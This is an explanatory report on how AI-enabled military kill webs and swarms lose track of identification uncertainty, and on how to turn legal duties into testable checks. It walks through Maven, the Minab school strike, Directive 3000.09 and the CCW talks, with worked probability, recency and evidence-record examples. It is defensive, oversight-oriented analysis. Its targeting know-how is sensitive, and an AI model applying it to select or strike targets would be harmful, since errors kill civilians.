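# Safeguards for AI-enabled military swarms and kill webs: preserving uncertainty, abstaining, and reconstructing decisions

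## What kill webs and swarms do, and where doubt gets lost

A kill web is a network that uses shared software to pass information from any suitable sensor to any suitable decision-maker or weapon. A swarm is a group of uncrewed machines that divide and coordinate tasks among themselves. Both depend on software to identify distant objects, and its identifications are often uncertain. Safeguards keep that uncertainty attached to each identification until someone decides what to do about the object, make the system abstain when the evidence is too poor, and let investigators reconstruct the decision afterwards.

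### From chain to web

The kill chain, the older arrangement, is a fixed sequence that in its simplest form runs from one sensor through one commander to one weapon. It is hard to rearrange, and it breaks if one link breaks. One advantage is that the commander tends to know which sensor produced a report and what that sensor is bad at. In a kill web, the report may come from a sensor the commander has never worked with.

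In *ACK*, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, describes a decision aid that commanders would use to pick sensors, weapons and support from any service, in place of "limited, monolithic, pre-defined kill chains". *Distributed Kill Chains* (O'Donoughue, McBirney and Persons, 2021) sets out four increasingly flexible stages that DARPA envisions. In the first, engineers link existing systems by hand. In the second, they prepare systems for several configurations. In the third, the "adaptive kill web", semi-automated software selects a ready-made web before a mission. In the fourth, forces compose new webs during the campaign, and the human decision-maker limits the scale. A planner may see that person as a bottleneck, but they are also the last person who might notice that something is wrong.

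Defense.info's *From Kill Chain to Kill Web* reserves the term "kill web" for networks in which "any sensor can cue any shooter", and contrasts them with systems that share a display but each still rely on their own sensor. The difference matters to a reviewer because an error in shared data can cause other machines to act, whereas one on a shared display may mislead a viewer.

Swarms raise the same problem among the machines. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, sorts swarms by how they are coordinated. One controller may direct every machine, or a hierarchy of controllers may each direct a group. Where there is no central planner, the machines allot tasks by voting or auction, or react to one another. Kayser and Pletsch warn of error cascades, in which one drone malfunctions and its error changes the behaviour of the rest.

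People use the word "swarm" loosely. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls it one of the most overused words in the war in Ukraine, where commentators routinely apply it to any large drone attack. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, argue that Ukraine already uses swarm systems. *Multi-drone control* (2026), from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, documents a more modest case. An operator marks an area on a map, software plans collision-free routes for a group of cargo drones, and the operator takes manual control of each drone in the final minutes. The planning is central, and there is little sign that the drones divide the work among themselves.

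### Advice and autonomy

A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares how identification errors cause harm in each. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian object for a military one can attack it immediately, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it.

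The weapon and the advisory software need different precautions. People must set limits on the weapon's area, duration and target type before activating it, and keep some means of stopping it. For the advisory software, it matters most that users can challenge, correct or disregard its output. They may not do so because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated output over one's own judgement.

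A single machine can fall into both categories. The Patriot air-defence system, an example from Blanchard and Bruun, has a manual mode, where the operator decides to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system engages by itself. A reviewer should therefore classify a system mainly by the configuration in use rather than the product's name. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a criticism of one kind of military AI does not always apply to another. Diplomats have mostly concentrated on autonomous weapons, but a UN conference on them fell short of a treaty mandate in November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

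### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented network of this kind is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, and the data company Palantir integrates the system's software. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Washington think tank CSIS, which drew partly on unpublished Palantir documentation.

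Maven combines many data feeds in one map-based interface. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has drawn on more since. Computer-vision models find and label objects in live video or satellite images, and the screen shows each object in a yellow box. People can check the labels. An algorithm then proposes and ranks the units that could act, and a user can give the order and watch the result in the same program. Large language models answer questions about documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude supplied these functions into 2026. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon told its vendors to remove Claude, and Anthropic went to court. CSIS could not say which model would replace it.

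By the definitions above, Maven as publicly described is decision support. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by September. The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. The same official told the audience at the conference Harper covered that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. Many people worked in parallel, so this rate does not show how long each review took.

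Whether this speed reduces accuracy is disputed. CSIS claims that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour. It cites an exercise in which a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. That comparison measures productivity, and CSIS gives no error rate for either cell. The smaller cell also leaves far fewer people in a position to object. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, though other factors also contributed to the harm there. On this evidence, CSIS's claim about rigour seems unproven.

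### One contact on its way through the network

A contact is an object that sensors have detected but nobody has yet identified with certainty. Suppose a contact beside a building may be an A, a B or something else, and the rules forbid any action against a B. The network handles the contact in eight stages: stored intelligence, detection, classification, fusion, assignment, approval, action and record. Real networks repeat or merge some of these stages.

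**Stored intelligence.** Before any sensor turns towards the contact, a database already holds an entry about the site. From this entry, analysts expect one in five objects there to be an A. The age of the source is the uncertainty most easily lost here, because an undated judgement from nine years ago looks the same as one made this morning. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the US military compiles target lists over decades, with lawyers scrutinising them and reviewers checking them again in the last day or two before a strike. A reviewer who has outdated information and does not compare old satellite images with new ones has little reason to object. Albergotti's sources give much the same explanation for the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

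**Detection.** A detector marks only the objects it finds. If it has an independent 80% chance of finding each of five objects, it finds all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). When it misses one, the operator sees four boxes and no sign of the fifth object. An area that no sensor has searched can look as empty as one that a sensor has searched carefully.

**Classification.** Software now gives the contact a label and an identification probability, which is the system's stated probability that the contact is what its label says. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance of an A is odds of 1 to 4. Each new report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

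new odds = old odds × (chance of this report if the contact is an A ÷ chance of this report if it is not)

Suppose a camera system reports "A" for 80% of true As and 20% of everything else. An "A" report then has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 20 = 4, which raises the odds that the contact is an A from 1:4 to 1:1. The contact now has a 50% chance of being an A, a 40% chance of being a B and a 10% chance of being something else. If the software forwards only the most likely label, the next program receives "A" without the 40% chance that the contact is a B, a forbidden object.

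The percentage may itself be wrong. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 90% of the cases it gives 90% prove correct. Suppose a model labels 100 contacts at 90% confidence and gets 90 right. If it gets 76 of 80 right on open ground (95%) but only 14 of 20 in towns (70%), it is well calibrated overall but badly overconfident in towns, where a mistake is most likely to hurt civilians. A calibrated model may also be uninformative. If 30% of all contacts are type A, a program that gives every contact a 30% chance of being type A is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one contact from another.

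A system's classification can also be uncertain for two different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. At long range in haze, for example, two types of object may produce the same blurred image, and more training won't separate them, though a closer look might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and arises when a detected object resembles nothing in the training data. More images from the same camera may not help then, and the system needs a different kind of evidence or a person who knows the object.

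A single probability cannot show whether the image is blurred or the object is unfamiliar. Suppose developers train five versions of a model separately and run each on the same contact. For a blurred image, the five give probabilities of 52, 49, 50, 51 and 48%. For an unfamiliar object, they give 95, 10, 80, 5 and 60%. Both sets average 50%, but the wide spread in the second shows that the models have no reliable basis for classifying the object. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, however, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Kayser and Pletsch mention an algorithm for telling huskies from wolves that relied on snow, since most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. Five versions trained on those pictures might well all label a husky in the snow a wolf.

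**Sensor fusion** combines several reports into one estimate of what and where a contact is. The table below adds a radar and a third sensor to the camera. All three have the same error rates and err independently.

| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio | Odds of an A | Chance of an A | Chance of a B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored intelligence only | – | 1:4 | 20% | 64% |
| Camera reports an A | 4 | 1:1 | 50% | 40% |
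| Radar also reports an A | 4 | 4:1 | 80% | 16% |
| Third sensor looks and does not report an A | ¼ | 1:1 | 50% | 40% |

Two kinds of doubt can be lost here, one about shared errors and one from missing reports. If the "radar" report really came from a second program that reread the camera's image, it may add no evidence. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, and the chance of an A should stay at 50%, but software that still multiplies the odds by 4 arrives at 80%. If the third sensor reports nothing, the chance falls back to 50%, but only if the network records that the sensor looked. Software that treats the missing report as no information leaves the chance at 80%.

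All of these calculations still depend on the old database entry. If, say, only one object in twenty at the site is now an A, the starting odds should be 1:19. The agreeing camera and radar reports raise those odds to 16:19, a 46% chance of an A, but the network displays 80%.

**Assignment** matches contacts with tasks, sensors or weapons. Suppose the third sensor was never available, so the contact arrives with an 80% chance of being an A and a 16% chance of being a B. An assignment program that accepts only one label per contact puts it in the queue for As, beside contacts that are 99% certain to be As. Because B is a forbidden object, a 16% chance of one ought to send the contact to a different queue for another look.

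**Approval.** The approver sees a box, a label and perhaps a ranked list of options. The reason for hesitating can be lost at this stage, and the approval may add false confidence. The approver can be treated as one more sensor. If someone accepts 98% of correct labels and 98% of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the approval carries no information about the contact, but everyone downstream will take it for human confirmation. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes the Chatham House researcher Nilza Amaral, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality". An autonomous weapon has no approval step at this point. The people who activated it approved a type of object in advance, without having seen this one.

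**Action.** Here the right action is to send a sensor for a second look, then hold or refer the case if that settles nothing. But the contact may have left since the last sighting and another object may have taken its place, in which case the 80% applies to something that is no longer there. A label that omits the time of the last observation hides this possibility.

**Record.** If the network stores only "A, approved", nobody can later recover the 16%, or find out whether the radar report was independent or whether the third sensor ever looked. The loss also affects later decisions, because the record is kept as intelligence. According to Klare, Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. A probable A may therefore be treated as an established fact about the site, which would raise the starting odds of A for the next contact there.

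## Turning legal and policy duties into testable requirements

The laws of war already require commanders to deal with doubt, but they use phrases such as "everything feasible", which a program cannot check. Before engineers can build this duty into a network, someone has to turn it into a condition with a number, a date and a responsible person.

### What the treaty requires

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50(1), a person counts as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Article 52(3) requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, are not being used to support military action. Article 57(2) requires the people who plan or order an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military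 objective. It also requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

The word "feasible" was a compromise. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) recounts that the treaty's negotiators rejected a draft requiring attackers to "ensure" that they had identified a military objective. The duty therefore concerns effort rather than results, and a commander may take into account the danger to friendly forces and the shortage of reconnaissance. This makes it easier to write a testable requirement, because a tester can measure effort, for example by checking records to see whether anyone looked at a site last week.

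Most states are parties to the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it. The US accepts that the rules of distinction (attacking only military objectives) and proportionality bind it as customary law, according to the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to state that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. Since July 2023, it has instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

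Even states that accept the presumption disagree about how much doubt triggers it, as Sari's comparison shows. Under a commentary from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), attackers should seek more information even in cases of "slight doubt", a standard many lawyers reject as unrealistic. Britain applies the presumption only when doubt is "substantial". France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty", and the US for an honest belief that rests on more than speculation. Norway requires that the object be more likely than not a lawful target, which means a probability above 50%. None of the other standards converts directly into a number. Suppose the contact beside the building would be a lawful target if it were an A. An 80% probability that it is an A would meet Norway's standard but fail the ICRC's. A programmer told only to "comply with the law on doubt" therefore cannot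 know which standard to implement.

### When verification has to happen

Sari's main argument concerns when the duty to verify applies. Under NATO doctrine, staff select targets by narrowing a pool of candidates in stages. Analysts find an object and gather intelligence about it. Others test the quality of that intelligence. Targeting staff and lawyers then decide whether the object is a military objective, and a commander approves it. Just before any engagement, the unit on the spot must confirm that the object in front of it is the one headquarters examined. The duty to verify applies throughout this process and has four components: gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the object under the law, and confirming that this is the same object.

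The last component matters because the duty applies to each object, not to a category. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether a shape on a sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Headquarters cannot establish this either, because it works from intelligence, sometimes weeks before an attack. Under the Danish and Norwegian military manuals, placing something on an approved target list does not fulfil the duty. The British manual requires constant review of such lists and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the formation moves elsewhere.

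Legal checks are harder to time for an autonomous weapon, because the operator who activates it does not know which object it will select. The ICRC says people must assess every possible strike before activation, for the whole area and period of operation, which in practice means tightly limiting both. Sari counters that nobody can classify an object before a person or machine has selected it, so part of the duty remains after activation. The weapon can then return control to a person, perform the remaining checks itself, or disengage whenever it cannot perform one.

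Sari has the better reading of Article 57, which refers to "the objectives to be attacked" and not to types of objective. A designer can still limit the area and duration in advance, as the ICRC wants, and also require a fresh check on the individual object. The ICRC itself holds that attackers must keep their information up to date until the attack begins.

Any check on stored intelligence must therefore run at assignment, again at approval, and once more immediately before action, since days may pass between these stages.

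### The US directive and its revision

The Department of Defense's rules come closer to an engineering standard. Its Directive 3000.09 (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further input. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, and again after changes. According to a 2023 department notice, senior officials must also review any autonomous weapon before development and deployment, unless it meets specific exemptions.

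The rule on time and area is nearly testable because it states a condition and what to do when the condition fails. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" includes neither. The directive governs weapons, so it does not clearly cover purely advisory software such as Maven.

The 2023 text may be replaced. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The Pentagon had 90 days, until early September, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). It is unclear whether a new version has taken effect, so any requirement that relies on the directive should cite the edition by date.

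The dispute over the rewrite is partly about definitions. Tan argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and that the existing definitions should be updated, not replaced. The definition determines which systems go to senior review, but some products are hard to classify. Sari describes a guided munition whose operator normally assigns it one target. If it cannot find that target, the manufacturer says the user's own policy determines whether it may engage another. A change of policy could therefore turn the same munition from semi-autonomous to autonomous.

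Another critic, Senator Gallego (2026), wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

The proposed defence bill for 2027 would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving such weapons to Congress and share details of its safety testing. The bill refers to human judgement but does not define it. A statute would still be harder to remove than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself.

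Vendors are less able than before to limit how the military uses their models. Arms Control Today describes a new Pentagon policy under which vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic arose when the company refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. If vendors cannot restrict use by contract, the restrictions have to come from law, policy and the buyer's own requirements.

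### The Geneva conference of November 2026

International negotiations will not produce the missing numbers soon. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. They decide by consensus, so each has a veto. According to Jurist, they gave an expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, and postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding.

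About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International. The US, Russia and Israel opposed them. Jurist reports that seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. The US preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The conference's Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument.

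*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a treaty supporter, describes how the draft's wording weakened overnight. At about 2 a.m., the draft would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The earlier draft had already left the instrument's legal force open, so the last changes mainly loosened what it must contain.

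The expert group has a draft, the "rolling text", and Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states accept this work as a basis for negotiations. Sari reads the June 2026 version as requiring people to exercise judgement and control that suit the context, but not constant direct control. The draft does not specify which parts of verification a machine may perform. Even if states adopted it unchanged, an engineer could not tell from it when the system should hold.

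### Writing the requirement

The people who build or buy a network therefore have to choose the numbers themselves. An accuracy figure is a poor choice because the share of identifications that are false depends on what the system encounters. In the Lieber Institute article, the law professor Charles Trumbull describes a hypothetical weapon that correctly recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but also mistakes 10% of school buses for them. If it encounters 100 armoured vehicles and 10 buses, it labels 99 vehicles correctly and one bus wrongly, so 1% of its identifications are false. If it encounters 10 armoured vehicles and 100 buses, it labels about 10 of each as armoured vehicles, so half of its identifications are false, even though it is still "99% accurate". Trumbull proposes limiting where and when the system may operate, including an exclusion zone around schools, and a tester can check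 whether the system stays within such limits.

A usable requirement has a measurable condition and a threshold, and it names the owner who sets the threshold and answers for it. It also specifies what the system does by default when data are missing, and who may waive the requirement and how.

The instruction "do not proceed if the site's function has not been verified recently" follows from Article 57(2) and addresses the kind of outdated information that Albergotti's sources blamed for the strike on the school in Minab. But as written, a reviewer could satisfy it by opening a nine-year-old entry and clicking "confirm".

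The condition should therefore depend on when someone last observed what the site is used for, not on when someone last edited or approved the entry. One observation may not be enough. Sari notes that the Danish manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent. The requirement can specify two observations from different kinds of source, and count two reports drawn from the same image as one.

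"Recently" needs a number, which depends on how fast sites change. Suppose records show that 5% of sites of this kind change function in a year. If the rate is steady, the chance that a site has not changed after *t* years is 0.95 to the power *t*. An owner who accepts at most a 1% chance of an unnoticed change has to check the site again before that figure falls below 0.99, which happens after 0.196 years, or about 71 days. In a war, schools become shelters and offices move, and 5% might change in a month. The owner would then have to check again within 0.196 months, or about six days. Even at the peacetime rate, an entry based on a nine-year-old observation has a 37% chance of being out of date. These limits are generous because they assume that the last observation was correct.

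Suppose the owner sets the maximum age of observations at six days. Analysts observe the site on the 1st of the month, a commander approves a plan on the 5th, and the action is due on the 8th. The check passes at approval, when the observations are four days old, but fails when repeated just before the action, when they are seven days old. The system then holds the action and requests new observations, which it would not have done if it had checked only at approval.

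Missing data can defeat a rule that looks sound. A program might block a site if its last observation is more than six days old. If the date is blank, many databases treat that comparison as neither true nor false, so the program doesn't block the site. A safer rule lets a site continue only if the program finds two observations at most six days old. A blank date then fails the check. A future date, or a new report that contradicts the old ones, should also fail.

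The owner should be a named officer, not the vendor, because a vendor does not plan or decide upon attacks. Ideally, the officer belongs to a different unit from the one under pressure to act quickly. Ownership assigns responsibility within the organisation; criminal and state responsibility follow their own rules.

Waivers need as much care as the threshold. Under Directive 3000.09, the deputy defence secretary can waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense noted that either no weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver, and an outsider could not tell which. Every waiver should therefore be recorded with a name, a reason and an expiry time, and someone should keep count of the waivers granted.

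Urgency is also a weaker reason for a waiver than it appears, because it does not make old information more reliable. If the urgency comes from something happening at the site now, someone has observed it, and that observation may itself be fresh evidence of the site's function. An officer may relax the organisation's own six-day margin, but nobody in the organisation can waive Article 57.

| Part | Example for one type of site in wartime |
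|---|---|
| Condition | Two dated observations from different kinds of source show the site's current function |
| Threshold | Both are at most six days old at assignment, at approval and immediately before action |
| Owner | A named officer outside the operational unit, who reviews the limit every month |
| Default | If a date is missing or impossible, or reports conflict, hold and request another look |
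| Waiver | A named senior officer may extend the limit to ten days for one site, in writing, for 24 hours; nobody may waive a missing observation or a conflict |

The numbers are illustrative, but a tester can now write down the correct result before running the system. A case with five-day-old observations should go on to the next check, while one with seven-day-old observations should be held unless a valid waiver exists. An entry edited this morning but based on a nine-year-old photograph should also be held unless there is a valid waiver. An enforcement monitor, a separate and simple program that can block proposed actions, could apply the rule without using any AI model.

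### Can a threshold replace legal judgement?

Many lawyers would object that no table like this can capture the law. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that classifying people and objects involves judgements of context and value that cannot be reduced to a quantitative formula. Sari rejects the ICRC's conclusion that machines may never make legal assessments, but also thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold of certainty. The legally required certainty varies with the military advantage at stake and the harm that a mistake would do, so any single threshold will be too lax in some cases and too strict in others.

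The objection succeeds against a threshold that authorises action, but it is much weaker against one that only forbids it. The six-day limit stops a case on day seven, but on day five people must still judge whether the site is a military objective and whether the expected harm is excessive. Sari similarly argues that a machine does what the presumption of civilian status requires by withholding action whenever its confidence is too low.

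Sari goes further and argues that a sufficiently capable machine could in some circumstances perform all four components of verification. The argument for thresholds that forbid an attack does not support this, because a machine can hold back without settling an object's status, but it must make a positive finding about that object to proceed. That finding may rest on learned visual features that only roughly match the legal category.

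A threshold can also allow what it should forbid. The classifier that was overconfident in towns would pass an 85% confidence threshold there, even though its real accuracy was 70%. The recency rule is less prone to this problem because it depends on dates, though someone who observed a building recently can still misread it.

The more practical danger is that people come to treat a passed check as permission. The owner can look for this by counting how often reviewers refuse cases that passed every check. If they refuse none of several hundred, the checks may be excellent, or the reviewers may have stopped examining the cases carefully. To help tell which, the owner can add a few exercise cases that pass every check but that a lawyer would reject.

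A limit that is too strict also causes problems, because a hold can leave friendly forces or civilians exposed to a real threat, and officers who meet needless holds every day will learn to waive them. If they waive most of the holds that the six-day rule produces, the limit in practice is ten days. The owner then has to find more reconnaissance or openly justify a ten-day limit.

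## Keeping the age, source and disputes of intelligence attached to it

A limit on the age of observations works only if the database holds the right dates and if changes that analysts notice reach the people who will act. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most accounts trace the strike to an old database entry that nobody had corrected. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so much of the story comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

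### The school in Minab

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. The nearby watchtowers had gone, three public entrances had opened, and a sports field had been painted on the asphalt. The school also had a website and had been online for years, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

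In 2019 an American analyst recorded that the site seemed to have changed, but did so in a digital tool not linked to the official target database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. A letter from 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cites press reports that reviewers returned to the site several times in later years and still left the database unchanged. Senator Kaine (2026), who also signed it, wrote separately that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

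The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both databases, passed the old label to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. When the agency's data are old, intelligence officers should check them against newer imagery. The New York Times could not establish why nobody had done so, but it reports that Iran's navy had been a lower priority for the agency than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

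The databases did contain warnings that the information needed updating. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed these warnings. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which retells an earlier CNN report, adds that a site could join a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. Analysts were short of time and first updated records of moving targets and of sites that threatened US forces. They left fixed sites until last, and some of those records were more than ten years old. Satellite images from December 2025 show dozens of children playing in the schoolyard.

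Few specialists in civilian harm remained to object. Harici reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one before the war. ProPublica's *Top commanders told Hegseth not to cut civilian protection program* reports that top commanders had advised against cutting the wider programme. No civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike, according to Erfan's (2026) *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

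The number of dead is still uncertain. In July AP (2026) reported that there was no complete list. The monitoring group Airwars (2026), which tried to identify victims by name, counts at least 157. A UN fact-finding mission also gives 157, including 123 children, while a separate UN communication cited information that at least 168 people died, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The senators' letter gives at least 175 dead, including about 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, which makes 182.

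### People, data or AI

Early accounts blamed people and their data. Albergotti, writing in March, argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can process far more images and public information than human reviewers. But in the review process Albergotti describes, computer vision compared old and new images only after a human reviewer noticed an anomaly and asked for the comparison. The software best able to find the change would therefore have run mainly on sites that someone already suspected.

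Officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably a common human error, not new technology. The newspaper compares the strike with the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people. The CIA, using outdated maps, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners wrongly assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

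Later accounts give AI a larger part. According to EconoTimes's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, people involved in the Pentagon's review said that Maven had included the site in its first-day recommendations, and that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Erfan adds that some of these staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it didn't. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) takes a middle position, citing former officials who said that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

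These accounts are mostly compatible. The false label was years old when the war began, and none of the accounts claims that Maven created it. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, some people relied on Maven for a check it was not performing. The evidence for that claim is weaker because it comes from unnamed people describing an unpublished review.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company may be right about the contract, in which case Central Command's staff were counting on a safeguard that nobody had a duty to provide. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. His view fits the duty to verify in Article 57. Human Rights Watch's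 *Iran* (2026) likewise treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has added more public information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

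This should help, because a comparison no longer depends on a reviewer becoming suspicious. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases. If it flags a building and nobody enters the finding in the official record, the warning will be as easy to lose as the analyst's note from 2019.

### What an evidence record holds

An evidence record is a database entry that includes its source, date, confidence and any recorded dispute. It also needs links to every record derived from it. In the example below, an imaginary building may be an A or a B, and the rules forbid action against a B.

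| Field | Example | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Building 2 only, east of the fence | One label covers two buildings with different uses |
| Claim and confidence | An A, 98% sure on the collection date | A likely label turns into a certain one |
| Source | One satellite image, read by one analyst | Two readings of one image count as two sources |
| Collection date | 3 March 2019 | An old image passes for a new one |
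| Last verification | 3 March 2019 | A recent approval passes for a recent look |
| Dissent | Second analyst, June 2021: new entrance, may be a B. Open | An objection stays in another tool |
| Derived records | Plan 7, lists 12 and 15, one map layer | A correction misses the copies |

The subject field matters because sites can be divided. An entry for a whole compound may have been correct when written but become wrong for one building after a fence separated it from the rest. Whenever analysts see a new wall or entrance, they should split the record and give each part its own evidence.

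"Last verification" means the collection date of the newest observation that a person has compared with the label and found to support it. An analyst who rereads the 2019 image in 2026 may correct a mistake in the first reading, but learns nothing about what has happened to the building since 2019. The database can store the rereading date in a separate field that is not used to calculate age.

Any analyst who works on the site should be able to open a dispute. Closing one should require new evidence and sign-off from a named person other than the author of the original label. Otherwise the person who made the mistake can remove the objection to it. The software should show the dispute separately instead of averaging it into the confidence figure. If one analyst is 98% sure of the building's label and another thinks the building is now something else, averaging their views hides a disagreement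 that a new photograph might settle.

If disputes are easy to open, an enemy could fake one. Targeting experts cited by The Decoder suggest automatically checking sites against public services such as Google Maps, but anyone can register a false school there to protect a military building. A public listing should therefore trigger a hold and another look, and should not change the label by itself. The enemy can still waste analysts' time with false listings, but that is less harmful than ignoring a true one.

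### How confidence falls with age

The confidence in the record applies to the day of the observation. To get today's figure, the program multiplies it by the chance that the site has not changed since, the same quantity that set the six-day limit:

confidence now = confidence at last observation × (1 − yearly rate of change)^years

Suppose the label was 98% sure and 3% of such sites change function each year. After seven years, the confidence is 0.98 × 0.97⁷ ≈ 0.79. About one such label in five is now wrong, although nobody has made a new mistake. The figure drops below 95% after only about a year. (The formula ignores the small chance that a wrong label has since become right.)

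The 3% rate is an assumption, and an average can be badly misleading. Suppose a database contains 1,000 sites, of which 800 are runways and harbours that change at 1% a year and 200 are ordinary buildings at the edge of military compounds that change at 11% a year. In the first year, about 8 of the runways and harbours and 22 of the buildings change, so the average is 3%. The table gives the confidence in a label that began at 98%.

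| Years since last observation | Runways and harbours (1%) | All sites at the average rate (3%) | Edge buildings (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 95% | 87% |
| 3 | 95% | 89% | 69% |
| 7 | 91% | 79% | 43% |
| 10 | 89% | 72% | 31% |

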